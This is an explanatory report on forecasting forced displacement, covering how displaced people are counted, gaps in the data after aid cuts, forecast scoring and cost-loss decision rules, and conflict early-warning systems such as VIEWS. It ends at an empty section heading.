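# Forecasting forced displacement: how accurate it is and whether it changes what governments and aid agencies do

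## What is being forecast, and how displaced people are counted

Forced displacement is flight from home because of conflict, violence, persecution or disaster, within a country or across a border. Governments, aid agencies and researchers try to forecast it because shelter, food, clinics and border staff can take weeks or months to put in place, and people in flight need them within days. A forecast may cover how many people will flee, when, or where they will go, from a few days to several years ahead. Some forecasters fit statistical models to past crises, some simulate the choices of individual families, and many rely on analysts who know a country well. All of them need a record of past displacement to build their forecasts and check them afterward, but that record is less accurate than the published totals suggest.

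### The displaced groups

Refugees have crossed an international border to escape persecution, war or serious violence. Asylum seekers have asked another country for protection and are waiting for its decision. Internally displaced people have fled their homes but are still in their own country. Refugees have a treaty and a UN agency, UNHCR, to protect them, but internally displaced people are the responsibility of their own government, even though in some wars that government drove them out.

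UNHCR's *Global Trends* (2026) put the number of forcibly displaced people worldwide at 117.8 million at the end of 2025. Of these, 68.7 million were internally displaced, 35.6 million were refugees or people in a similar position, 9 million were asylum seekers, and 6 million were Palestine refugees in the care of a separate agency, UNRWA. The 35.6 million include some 6 million Venezuelans abroad, most of whom hold residence permits, not refugee status. The groups add up to more than 119 million, mostly because about 1.4 million people in Gaza are both Palestine refugees and internally displaced, and UNHCR counts them once in the total.

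UNHCR's total leaves out people who fled disasters. The Internal Displacement Monitoring Centre (IDMC), a research organisation in Geneva, counts those who stay in their own country. IDMC's *Global Report on Internal Displacement 2026* gives 82.2 million internally displaced people at the end of 2025, 68.6 million because of conflict and violence and 13.6 million because of disasters. UNHCR takes its global figure for internal displacement, 68.7 million, from IDMC, so its closeness to IDMC's 68.6 million doesn't independently confirm either figure.

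### Stock, flow and movements

Forecasters try to predict three quantities. The stock is the number of people living in displacement on a given date. The flow of people is the number newly displaced during a period. The number of movements is the total number of forced moves during a period, including repeat moves by the same person. Suppose a woman flees her village for a camp in January, flees the camp in April, and flees again in November. She adds one to the year's flow of people and three to its movements. She adds one to the stock on 31 December only if she is still away from home.

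In 2025 the number of movements rose while the number of displaced people fell, so the choice of measure determines whether displacement appears to have worsened. IDMC recorded 32.3 million internal movements because of conflict and violence, 60 per cent more than in 2024 and the highest figure on record. But the number of people living in internal displacement because of conflict fell by 7 per cent. The total including people displaced by disasters fell from 83.5 to 82.2 million, its first fall in a decade. UNHCR's global total also fell, by 5.4 million from 123.2 million.

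Returns explain much of this. UNHCR counted 14.7 million during the year, 10.3 million of them by internally displaced people. Iran explains most of the rest. Around ten million movements took place there over twelve days in June, when Israeli evacuation orders and American warnings led most of Tehran's population to leave the city. A telecommunications blackout made the estimate hard to confirm, and IDMC assumed that everyone had gone home after the war. Iran therefore accounted for almost a third of the world's conflict movements but added nobody to the number of people still displaced at the end of the year.

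The stock of displaced people at the end of a year equals the stock at the start, plus the people newly displaced, minus those who returned, settled elsewhere, left the country or died, plus or minus corrections to earlier estimates. Forecasting the stock therefore requires forecasting returns as well as new displacement, and returns depend on different factors, such as ceasefires, housing and the policies of host countries.

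UNHCR's published figures for Sudan nearly balance. It began with 11.6 million internally displaced people, added about half a million, subtracted 2.9 million returns and arrived at 9.1 million. The figures for the Democratic Republic of the Congo leave a gap of 1.5 million. The 6.9 million people displaced at the end of 2024, plus 3.9 million newly displaced, minus 3.6 million returns, make 7.2 million, but UNHCR's figure for the end of 2025 is 5.7 million. Some of the gap is people who crossed a border or settled somewhere, and some is probably corrections to older estimates, but the published totals do not separate the two.

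IDMC's figures for the same country and year are different again:

| Democratic Republic of the Congo, conflict | UNHCR | IDMC |
|---|---|---|
| Stock, end of 2024 | 6.9 million | 6.2 million |
| Stock, end of 2025 | 5.7 million | 4.3 million |
| Flow during 2025 | 3.9 million people | 9.7 million movements |

The last row compares two figures that both organisations call new displacement. UNHCR tries to count each person once, however often they move, while IDMC counts every move. Across the 40 countries where UNHCR reports on internal displacement, it estimates that 8.1 million people were newly displaced in 2025, while IDMC counts 18.6 million movements. That is 2.3 movements per person, but the ratio combines two methods and is not a measured average. Forecasts from a model trained on movements will look far too high when compared with counts of people.

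### Who does the counting, and how late

Refugees are the easier group to count, because they usually register with a government or with UNHCR. But the number registered can differ widely from the number who arrived. UNHCR had registered 834,200 Sudanese in Egypt by the end of 2025, while the Egyptian government reported 1.5 million arrivals since the war in Sudan began. Late registration can also put flight in the wrong year. UNHCR's figure for people who fled Myanmar in 2025 includes Rohingya who had reached Bangladesh earlier but were registered only that year. Refugee totals can also change because the counting method changes. The number of Palestine refugees in Lebanon dropped from 486,300 to 228,300 because UNRWA changed how it estimates them.

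Internally displaced people often do not register with anyone. Some governments, such as Colombia's, keep registers of them. Elsewhere the main source is often the Displacement Tracking Matrix of the International Organization for Migration (IOM), the UN's migration agency. According to IOM's *DTM Insight February 2026* (2026), the matrix operated in 91 countries in 2024. Its figures are estimates rather than census counts. Enumerators visit camps and villages in rounds and ask key informants, local people such as camp managers or village heads, roughly how many families have arrived.

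IDMC compiles data that others collect. For 2025 it reviewed more than 4,500 documents, including media reports, from 630 sources and compared them with one another. Between 2016 and 2024 it had several independent sources for two-thirds of the countries it monitored and a single primary source for the rest.

The organisations that count displaced people also have an interest in the results, and the donors who fund the counts sometimes welcome a falling number. *The International Organization for Migration as a Data Entrepreneur*, a chapter on the use of the matrix in Haiti and along West and Central African migration routes, argues that one of the matrix's political functions has been to showcase the success of donors' policies. It also warns of a statistical "erasure" of people who still need help after they drop out of the count. The matrix is still useful, and for many countries there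 is nothing better.

Some counts are also out of date. Of the countries and territories where IDMC monitored conflict displacement, 27 per cent had figures from December 2025, about half had an assessment from earlier in the year, and one in five had none from 2025. The latest assessment in Afghanistan dated from July 2023. In Burkina Faso the last available count, of nearly 2.1 million people, dates from March 2023, and OCHA's *Burkina Faso, Mali and Western Niger* (2026), an overview by the UN's humanitarian coordination office, still gave 2.1 million in April 2026. A forecast of no change in Burkina Faso over those three years would therefore appear almost exactly right, even if the true number of displaced people had changed.

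Publication adds further delay. UNHCR issues its end-of-year figures in June and its mid-year figures in October or November, and marks both as provisional. A forecaster working in January 2026 had no official count for December 2025 and had to estimate the current number of displaced people before forecasting. To narrow that gap, UNHCR now publishes "nowcasts", estimates of current refugee and asylum-seeker numbers based on registrations and government statistics. UNHCR's *Mid-Year Trends* (2026), the latest full count, gives 69.4 million internally displaced people at the end of June 2026, 1 per cent more than six months before.

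Forecasts of displacement are checked against figures that are themselves estimates, and improving the forecasting model cannot show which estimate is right. Suppose someone had predicted in 2024 that the Democratic Republic of the Congo would have 5 million internally displaced people at the end of 2025. The forecast would have been 0.7 million too low by UNHCR's figure and 0.7 million too high by IDMC's.

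### Goma

The Congolese figures are imprecise, and they can also fall because displaced people have been forced out of the sites where they were living. At the end of 2024, more than 714,000 internally displaced people were living in Goma, the capital of North Kivu province, and the surrounding territory of Nyiragongo. The armed group M23 took the city in January 2025, then dismantled or destroyed most of the displacement sites and forced the people in them to leave. According to IDMC, the number of internally displaced people in Goma and Nyiragongo fell by more than 97 per cent.

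Few of them had found safety. Many returned to houses that had been destroyed in the fighting or occupied by strangers. There was unexploded ordnance on their land, and armed groups kept them from their fields. UNHCR lists forced recruitment, extortion and gender-based violence among the dangers they faced, and adds that many went back to areas of active fighting or moved to places with little or no aid. IDMC writes that the national decline "should not be mistaken for progress". The statistics count people as returns even if they go back to their home areas under threat, and each return lowers the number of people recorded as displaced.

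So one offensive increased movements and reduced the stock of displaced people. A forecast of a sharp fall in the Congolese stock for 2025 would have scored well for accuracy, but an agency that treated it as a forecast of need would have sent less aid to North Kivu in a year when people there needed more.

It is also unclear how well they were counted. Several regular reports on displacement in the country stopped in 2025, including those of the US Agency for International Development, and some of the matrix's nationwide assessments were interrupted. IDMC lists the Democratic Republic of the Congo among the large crises that still had reliable, up-to-date information. But elsewhere in the same publication it describes the number of people displaced at the end of the year as the best available estimate and not a comprehensive figure, which seems the safer description.

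### The loss of data since 2025

Those interruptions were part of wider cutbacks. The Star reported in *UN migration agency chief sees budget cuts worsening in 2026* (2025) that IOM expected its budget to fall from $4 billion to $2.89 billion after aid cuts by the United States, which had supplied over 40 per cent of its funding. IDMC looked at 26 countries where the Displacement Tracking Matrix had run assessments in 2024. In 2025, the number of assessment rounds fell in 19 of them, including 11 that had no assessment at all.

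At first, the cuts did less damage to published data than their size would suggest. *Changes to data availability on HDX in 2025* (2026), an assessment by OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data of the datasets on its public exchange, found that the availability of up-to-date data fell by 9 per cent for internally displaced people and 18 per cent for returnees. Agencies had postponed lay-offs, found emergency money and concentrated on the worst crises. In Sudan, IOM cancelled the contracts of more than 100 enumerators, which disrupted displacement data until emergency funding arrived.

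Many of the postponed lay-offs have since happened. At the start of 2026, UNHCR and IOM reported about 40 per cent fewer data staff. IOM had covered all of Somalia in 2024 but now expected to collect data in only four or five locations there, and it planned similar reductions in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia and Mozambique.

OCHA's *Safeguarding Humanitarian Information Systems in West and Central Africa*, published in April 2026, describes a drastic reduction in the region's capacity to manage information and says that core data systems, including the Displacement Tracking Matrix, "are collapsing". In a Regional Protection Working Group survey from the same month, *Sustaining Protection Under Pressure*, 73.3 per cent of organisations in the region reported cuts to their protection budgets. Protection monitoring, the routine recording of threats to civilians, was among the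 activities hit hardest. Food data, which many displacement models use as an input, have also become scarcer. The Center for Global Development reports that the World Food Programme held only 800,000 survey interviews in 2025, down from more than a million.

Missing data probably does not explain most of the global fall in the number of displaced people in 2025. By IDMC's figures, the stock of people displaced by conflict fell by 2.4 million in Sudan, 1.9 million in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 1.4 million in Syria and 0.9 million in Lebanon. These declines total 6.6 million, more than the worldwide decline of 4.9 million, and all four countries had large returns, forced or otherwise. Missing data is more likely to distort the figures for movements. When enumerators make three rounds instead of four, as in Haiti in 2025, they miss some short flights altogether, and displacement in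 places nobody visits goes unrecorded. IDMC already treats its 2025 figures for Burkina Faso, Mali and Lebanon as underestimates.

When making cuts, agencies have kept counting displaced people where a crisis is already large and stopped where little was happening. This is a particular problem for forecasting, because forecasters most need a baseline in those quieter places to notice a change.

### From the count to the aid

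Counting displaced people is the first step in a process that is meant to end with aid. Records of past fighting and flight are used to forecast where violence is likely, and a displacement forecast then estimates how many people that violence will displace. Someone has to present the result as a warning to a minister or the head of an agency, who has to decide to act. A donor or a fund then releases money, which staff on the ground use to provide food, cash or shelter. Some schemes use a trigger, a rule agreed beforehand about which forecast or observation will release the money. An error in the count can affect every later step, but aid can also fail to arrive when the data and forecast are correct, because nobody with a budget acted on the warning.

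## How forecasts are scored, and why rare events mislead

A displacement forecast may be a number (40,000 people will arrive next month), a warning that a surge is coming, or the probability of a surge. Forecasters score each type differently, but many of the scores look good when the event is rare or the quantity changes slowly, even if the forecaster knows nothing.

### Percentage errors

For a single number, the obvious score is the absolute error, the gap between the forecast and what happened. The average gap over many forecasts is the mean absolute error. Some forecasters square the gaps before averaging them, so that one very large miss outweighs many small ones. To compare places of different sizes they often use the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which divides each gap by the actual figure. With n forecasts, and Σ standing for the sum over all of them:

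MAPE = (100 / n) × Σ ( |forecast − actual| / actual )

A forecast of 150 arrivals when 100 people come has an error of 50 per cent, and so does a forecast of 15,000 when 10,000 come. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz (2022), in *Predictive modeling of movements of refugees and internally displaced people*, point out that either error may matter more in practice. Supplies for 5,000 extra people are harder to find than supplies for 50. But a region that regularly receives 10,000 people may already have the staff and warehouses, while 50 unexpected arrivals can be too many for a place without them.

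MAPE also caps the error of a forecast that is too low at 100 per cent, but sets no limit on the error of one that is too high. Choosing models by MAPE therefore favours those that forecast too few people. When nobody arrives, the formula divides by zero and gives no score.

Almost any method can forecast the stock, the total number of displaced people, with a small percentage error. Suppose 5 million people are displaced in a country at the start of a month. A forecaster expects 20,000 more, but 200,000 flee and nobody returns. The forecast of the flow was 90 per cent too low, but the forecast of the stock was 5.02 million against an actual 5.2 million, an error of only 3.5 per cent. The stock error is small because both totals include the 5 million people who were already displaced, even though the forecast missed most of the new displacement.

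### Skill against a no-change forecast

The usual remedy is to compare the forecast with one that took no effort. The no-change forecast simply repeats the latest known value, and skill measures the improvement on it:

skill = 1 − (error of the model / error of the no-change forecast)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one as accurate as repeating the last value has a skill of 0, and a less accurate one has negative skill. For 2025, when UNHCR's global total fell from 123.2 to 117.8 million, a no-change forecast would have been wrong by 4.6 per cent. A forecast of 121 million would have been wrong by 2.7 per cent, with a skill of 0.41. A forecast of 124 million would have been wrong by only 5.3 per cent, but its skill would have been −0.15.

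Other simple benchmarks include the average of past values and a straight line drawn through them. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz argue that the comparison that matters is with the forecast staff on the ground would have made without a model. That forecast is usually an expert's guess, and many organisations keep no formal record of how they reach such decisions.

### Warnings and the base rate

A warning can be a hit (a surge follows) or a false alarm (none does). Silence can be a miss (a surge comes anyway) or a correct rejection. Three ratios summarise the counts:

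precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

recall = hits / (hits + misses)

false-alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections)

*Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015) describes a case from Britain in which flooding followed 9 of 36 flood advisories, a precision of 25 per cent. Calculating the recall would also require a count of the floods that came without an advisory.

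These counts depend on how long the forecaster waits for the event. In *Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action* (2016), Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues describe a flood that arrives five days after the forecast date. Someone checking the forecast day by day would record a false alarm and a miss, but an aid agency whose preparations remain effective for 30 days would record a hit.

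High precision is hard to reach because surges are rare. *An Early Warning Model for Forced Displacement* (Henningsen, 2025) describes a UNHCR model that includes 219 countries. If 3 per cent of them had a surge in a given month, that would be six or seven countries. A model that caught 80 per cent of surges would find about five. If it also wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the 212 quiet countries, it would produce about 21 false alarms, and only about one warning in five would be right.

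Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any number of countries. Write s for the base rate, H for recall and F for the false-alarm rate. Then:

P(surge | warning) = H × s / [ H × s + F × (1 − s) ]

With the figures above, precision is 0.024 / (0.024 + 0.097), or 20 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10 to 1 per cent raises precision to 71 per cent. Raising recall to 100 per cent, with the false-alarm rate still at 10 per cent, raises precision to only 24 per cent. This is because quiet countries outnumber surges by 32 to 1, so a 10 per cent false-alarm rate produces more false warnings than there are surges.

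Precision also depends on which countries the forecaster tests the model on. Suppose the same model, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, covers only countries in deep crisis, where 30 per cent have a surge. Its precision would be 77 per cent. Someone who sees that figure and applies the model to the whole world will find that only about 20 per cent of its warnings are right.

Accuracy, the share of all forecasts that turn out right, is a poor measure here because a forecaster who never warns of anything would score 97 per cent, higher than the model with 80 per cent recall, which scores about 90 per cent.

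### Choosing a threshold

Most models produce a risk score or a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a warning. A lower threshold catches more surges but also raises more false alarms. To evaluate a model without choosing a threshold, researchers plot its performance across all possible thresholds.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen surge has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen quiet case. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and guessing gives an area roughly equal to the base rate.

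Suppose a model ranks ten countries by risk, and the countries ranked first and fourth go on to have surges. Pairing each of these two with each of the eight quiet countries gives 16 pairs. The surge country ranks higher in 14 of them, so the area under the ROC curve is 14/16, or 0.875. A common way to calculate the precision-recall area is to average the precision at each surge country's rank. Precision is 1 out of 1 at first place and 2 out of 4 at fourth, so the average is 0.75.

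If we make surges rarer by replacing each quiet country with ten identical ones, the area under the ROC curve is still 0.875. But an agency working down the list would now go through 20 quiet countries between the first surge and the second. Precision at the second surge falls to 2 out of 22, and the precision-recall area drops to 0.55. This is why Henningsen chose the UNHCR model by its precision-recall area.

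### Scoring probabilities

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1 / n) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the surge comes and 0.49 if it doesn't.

Consider a forecaster who knows only the base rate, p, and forecasts it for every country every month. In a share p of cases the event happens and the forecast scores (1 − p)². In the remaining share, 1 − p, it scores p². The average is

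p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

which shrinks towards zero as the event becomes rarer. At a base rate of 20 per cent this forecaster scores 0.16, and at 1 per cent 0.0099. The score is 16 times better, and the forecaster still cannot tell one country from another.

Log loss has the same problem, though it treats confident mistakes more harshly:

log loss = −(1 / n) × Σ [ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

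When a surge occurs, a forecast of 10 per cent has a log loss of 2.3 and a forecast of 1 per cent has a log loss of 4.6. Their Brier scores are much closer, at 0.81 and 0.98. A forecast of zero has an infinite log loss, so analysts have to prevent models from producing probabilities of exactly 0 or 100 per cent.

The table shows how scores change as an event becomes rarer. The middle columns are for forecasters with no skill, and the last column is for a model with a constant recall of 80 per cent and a constant false-alarm rate of 10 per cent.

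| Base rate | Accuracy of never warning | Brier score of a constant forecast | Log loss of a constant forecast | Precision of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 | 89% |
| 20% | 80% | 0.160 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.090 | 0.33 | 47% |
| 3% | 97% | 0.029 | 0.13 | 20% |
| 1% | 99% | 0.010 | 0.06 | 7% |

A low Brier score means little without a comparison to p(1 − p) for the same data. At a base rate of 3 per cent, a model with a Brier score of 0.025 has a skill of only 0.14 against the constant forecast, even though its score is close to a perfect zero. The Brier scores of UNHCR's model also improve for larger and rarer flows, but much of that improvement could arise simply because p(1 − p) shrinks as events become rarer.

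In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2025) warns medical researchers against comparing scores across groups with different risks. In one of his simulations, forecasts that overstated every patient's risk by ten percentage points had a typical score of 0.064. In another group of patients, forecasts that gave everyone's exact risk scored 0.168. The biased forecasts appeared far better, with a lower score, because the event was inherently less predictable in the second group.

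### Calibration

Forecasts are well calibrated if events happen as often as the probabilities imply. For example, surges should follow about 30 per cent of the forecasts that put their chance at 30 per cent. A useful forecast also has to separate risky countries from safe ones, because always giving every country the base rate would be perfectly calibrated without doing so.

To measure calibration, analysts group similar forecasts and find the gap between the average forecast and the observed share of events in each group. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size, and the maximum calibration error is the largest gap. Suppose a model gives 200 countries a 2 per cent chance of a surge, and four of them have one, so the gap is zero. It gives another 20 countries a 40 per cent chance, and four of those have one, so the gap is 20 percentage points. The expected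 calibration error is only 1.8 points because 200 of the 220 countries are in the group with no gap. The maximum calibration error is 20 points, in the only group where anyone would act on the forecast.

Even that gap could be due to chance. If the true probability were 40 per cent, four or fewer of the 20 countries would still have a surge about 5 per cent of the time. With rare events, it can take years to collect enough high-risk forecasts to check them properly.

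### Forecasts given as distributions

Some forecasters give a probability for every possible outcome rather than a single number. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, asked for such forecasts in a contest to predict deaths in armed conflict, because an average does not show the risk of a very deadly month. An average of 1.2 deaths a month may describe a place where one or two people die most months, or a place with a 99 per cent chance of no deaths and a 1 per cent chance of 120.

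The main score in the contest was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ [ F(x) − 1(x ≥ y) ]² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be x or less, y is the actual outcome, and 1(x ≥ y) is 0 when x is below y and 1 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, such as whether the outcome will be at most 100, at most 101, and so on. A lower CRPS is better, and for a forecast of a single number it equals the absolute error.

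Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that 10,000 people will cross a border next month and a 90 per cent chance that nobody will. A forecaster who gives exactly those odds scores 0.1² × 10,000 = 100 if nobody comes and 0.9² × 10,000 = 8,100 if they do, an average of 900, where lower is better. Always forecasting zero averages 1,000, so knowing the exact risk improves the score by only a tenth. Forecasting the mean, 1,000 people, does much worse than either, with an average of 1,800.

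The contest's benchmarks show the same effect. In a typical month, nearly all of the small grid cells covering Africa and the Middle East have no deaths. A forecast of zero everywhere had an average CRPS of 0.45 over 2018–2023, better than a distribution made from each cell's previous 12 months (0.51) and the no-change forecast (2.15).

For whole countries, the best simple forecast used the previous 12 months and had a CRPS of 49, compared with 57 for always forecasting zero and 158 for forecasting no change. The no-change forecast beat the zero forecast every year from 2018 to 2021, then did slightly worse in 2022 and far worse in 2023, when it scored 679 against 54. It had repeated the death tolls of October 2022 for every month of 2023. The error probably came from Ethiopia, where a very deadly war ended in a truce in November 2022. Beating the no-change forecast in a year like that takes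 little skill, so it helps to know how other simple benchmarks did.

CRPS is also measured in the units of the outcome, here deaths, and it rises when wars kill more people. The forecast based on the previous 12 months scored 9 in 2019 and 124 in 2022, although the method had not changed. Hegre and colleagues warn against comparing these scores across different samples.

### When a warning is worth acting on

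None of these scores tells an agency whether to act. For that it also needs the cost of acting and the cost of doing nothing. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that action would avoid if the surge comes, and p the probability of the surge. Acting costs C whatever happens. Not acting costs L with probability p, or pL on average. Acting is cheaper on average when pL is greater than C, so the rule is:

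act when p > C / L

Meteorologists have used this cost-loss rule since the 1950s, and *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, still uses it to measure what forecasts are worth to different users.

If preparing for a surge costs $100,000 and avoids $1 million of losses when the surge comes, C / L is 10 per cent. An agency that acts on 100 warnings from the model whose warnings are right one time in five spends $10 million. Surges follow 20 of the warnings, so the agency avoids $20 million of losses, a net gain of $10 million, even though it prepared in vain 80 times. Preparing in 100 countries chosen at random would also cost $10 million but would avoid only $3 million of losses. If preparing cost $300,000 each time, the agency would lose $10 million by acting on the warnings.

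For any base rate, Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives the condition for warnings to beat never acting. With r for C / L:

H / F > [ r / (1 − r) ] × [ (1 − s) / s ]

With r at 10 per cent and a base rate of 3 per cent, a model is worth using only if its recall is at least 3.6 times its false-alarm rate. The example model's recall is 8 times its false-alarm rate, so it qualifies. At a base rate of 1 per cent the minimum rises to 11 times, and the same model is no longer worth using. For extremely rare events, Stephenson finds that a warning system is worth using on average only if it warns much less often than the events occur, which means it has to miss most of them.

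That holds for an agency that cares about average losses, but one that mainly fears a catastrophic month should accept more false alarms. In Stephenson's worked example, a false-alarm rate of 8 per cent gives the lowest average loss, while a rate of 23 per cent gives the best protection against very large losses.

Forecasts are worth most to users whose cost-loss ratio is close to the base rate, as *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) explains. If acting is very cheap relative to the loss it would prevent, an agency may as well always act, and if it is very expensive, the agency should hardly ever act.

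### What the rule assumes

A user can safely compare a forecast probability directly with C / L only if the probability is well calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as forecast. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) describes this direct comparison as taking the forecast "at face value". In the calibration example, surges followed only 20 per cent of the forecasts that gave a 40 per cent chance. An agency with a cost-loss ratio of 30 per cent would have acted on those forecasts and lost money.

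The threshold also depends on how well the action works, because L is the loss that the action avoids, which may be much less than the damage a surge does. If half the supplies go to the wrong town, L falls from $1 million to $500,000, the threshold doubles to 20 per cent, and the gain in the example disappears. Lopez, Coughlan de Perez and colleagues, in *Bridging forecast verification and humanitarian decisions*, advise agencies to check that a threshold holds for every plausible set of costs and losses. Some losses are hard to price. MacLeod, Kniveton and Todd (2021), in *Playing the long game*, also point out that the donors who pay for early action are not the people who suffer when it doesn't happen.

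Following the rule also brings a gain only on average, and that gain can take a long time to appear. MacLeod and colleagues simulated a yearly forecast of a disaster that strikes one year in five, with an action that costs $200 and avoids a loss of $1,000. The forecasts had a recall of 80 per cent, and 40 per cent of actions were in vain. After one year, about a quarter of the simulated agencies had done worse than if they had never acted. Only after around 20 years were 95 per cent of them better off. With a weaker forecast, similar to real ones for Kenya's less predictable rainy season, this took at least 50 years. An agency that pools warnings from many countries should see a gain sooner than a single country office.

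### False alarms and trust

Few programmes would last 20 years without a visible benefit. MacLeod and colleagues note that a programme can lose its supporters and be cancelled after a run of early false alarms, even if it would have proved beneficial later.

It is possible to include this in the rule by adding an extra cost, D, to every action taken in vain. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues do so in their 2015 paper, counting both the expense of taking supplies back to the warehouse and the damage to an agency's reputation. The condition becomes

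p > (C + D) / (L + D)

In the example with 100 warnings, the agency should ignore the warnings if each of the 80 false alarms costs more than $125,000 in lost trust and wasted effort, because the total would exceed the $10 million gain. But nobody has a good estimate of D for displacement, and it probably isn't constant, since a third false alarm in a row is likely to do more harm than the first. Researchers have begun to estimate it in other fields. Calvo's *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* reports a study that counts the long-term loss of public trust among the costs of a bad hurricane forecast.

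Practitioners say they would accept fewer false alarms than money alone might justify. If acting costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, it makes financial sense even when the forecast is wrong almost nine times in ten. But disaster managers at the Uganda Red Cross agreed that they could accept acting in vain only about half the time for three flood preparations. They dropped evacuation from the plan because about a quarter of them would not accept evacuating people in vain even once. British emergency responders said that if fewer than 70 per cent of flood alerts were right, all they could do was raise awareness.

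Misses also reduce trust, and some aid workers fear them more than false alarms. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz mention one who would rather destroy expired medical supplies than risk running short.

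## Forecasting armed conflict

War and other organised violence cause most forced displacement, so most displacement forecasts use a conflict forecast, or the data behind one, as an input. Conflict forecasters can predict fairly reliably where people will be killed next year, mainly because killings usually continue in the same places from one year to the next. They are much worse at predicting when fighting will break out or intensify, which is what an agency preparing for a surge in displacement most needs to know.

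### How the main systems work

An influential early effort was the Political Instability Task Force, a group of academics that the CIA began to fund in 1994. In 2010 Jack Goldstone and colleagues published its global model, which used only four facts about a country: its type of political regime, its infant mortality, whether its neighbours were in conflict, and whether the state discriminated against minorities. Two years ahead, it separated countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable with over 80 per cent accuracy. But when instability is rare, most warnings from a model this accurate can still be false. If 2 per cent of countries become unstable in a given year, and a model flags 80 per cent of them along with 20 per cent of the stable countries, only about one warning in 13 will be right.

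Newer systems issue forecasts every month, often for areas much smaller than a country. The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), forecasts conflict up to three years ahead, according to the university. It covers countries worldwide and, in Africa and the Middle East, also 13,110 grid cells, each half a degree wide (about 55 kilometres at the equator).

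Researchers at the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) first use news stories and other reports to record where and when people died in organised violence. VIEWS then adds up these deaths by month for each country and each cell. Its main forecasts cover state-based conflict, in which at least one side is a government, so they leave out a war between two militias.

The most useful predictors describe past violence, such as the deaths in each recent month, the time since the last death, and deaths in neighbouring cells. Older violence usually gets less weight. *The Currents of Conflict* (von der Maase, 2025) used for comparison a version of VIEWS in which the weight halved every 12 months. Other predictors include population, infant mortality, drought, political institutions and the distance to the capital.

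To forecast six months ahead, the modellers then match the conditions in each past month with the deaths six months later and fit a model to all the pairs. A forecast for 12 months ahead needs another model, fitted to pairs a year apart. Many of these models are random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, each fitted to a different random sample of the data. VIEWS combines the forecasts of several models into one. Its early versions gave the probability of conflict, while the model in its *Technical report presenting the new prediction model* (2022) forecasts the number of deaths.

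Long lead times force modellers to rely on older data. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2026), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, describe a forecast for December 2018 that used data up to October 2017, a lead time of 14 months. They could train that model only on conditions up to August 2016, the last month for which they had the outcome 14 months later.

ConflictForecast, by the economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, adds newspaper articles, on the theory that reporting on a country may change before violence begins. A topic model finds 15 groups of words that tend to appear in the same articles. One group might contain words about elections, and another words about soldiers and weapons. The model then summarizes each month's news about a country as 15 numbers, the share of the text on each topic. A random forest combines these with the country's history of violence to estimate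 the risk. Von der Maase (2025) points out in *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* that newspapers mostly cover national events, which makes it harder for this method to forecast violence in a particular district.

ACLED, an organisation that records political violence around the world, produces the Conflict Alert System (CAST). CAST forecasts how many battles, explosions and attacks on civilians will take place in each country and province over the coming months. It counts events rather than deaths, so a skirmish and a massacre each count as one event. CAST and VIEWS can therefore differ on where violence is getting worse and both be right.

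Officials may be reluctant to act on a forecast that nobody can explain. CAST therefore lists the variables behind each of its forecasts, and ConflictForecast shows which news topics raised or lowered the risk (Schincariol 2026, *The geometry of conflict*).

### The hard problem

A country at war this month will probably be at war next month. Suppose 26 of 200 countries have conflict deaths this month. Next month 24 of them have deaths again, and fighting breaks out in two of the other 174. A forecaster who predicts violence only where it is already happening identifies 24 of next month's 26 violent countries (92 per cent recall), and 24 of the 26 warnings are right (92 per cent precision). But the forecaster misses both outbreaks.

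Mueller and Rauh call predicting violence in places that have had little or none the "hard problem". In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022), they summarised more than four million newspaper articles with a topic model and scored forecasts for countries with a long peace separately from those for countries with recent violence. When they pooled all the countries, forecasts based on a simple history of violence were very hard to improve on. That history was little help in countries that had been at peace for years, but the news topics improved the forecasts there. Even so, most warnings about such countries will be false alarms because outbreaks are so rare. Mueller and Rauh argue that acting on them can still be worthwhile because war costs far more than prevention, which is the cost-loss rule from the previous section with a very large L.

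Later work has found the same difficulty on a finer scale. Schincariol looked at parts of Africa and the Middle East where people had died in conflict during the previous 12 months. About 10 per cent of later deaths occurred outside these zones, where a model that uses only recent nearby violence has no data on which to base a forecast. Sudden escalation inside the zones was also hard to forecast. Both Schincariol's model and VIEWS forecast too few deaths when the total over the next six months was more than three times that of the previous year.

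Mittermaier and colleagues describe a grid cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border. Their model put the chance of any deaths there at less than 1 per cent, but a significant number of people then died. They also found that their model predicted which cells would have violence better than it predicted in which months violence would occur.

### The open competitions

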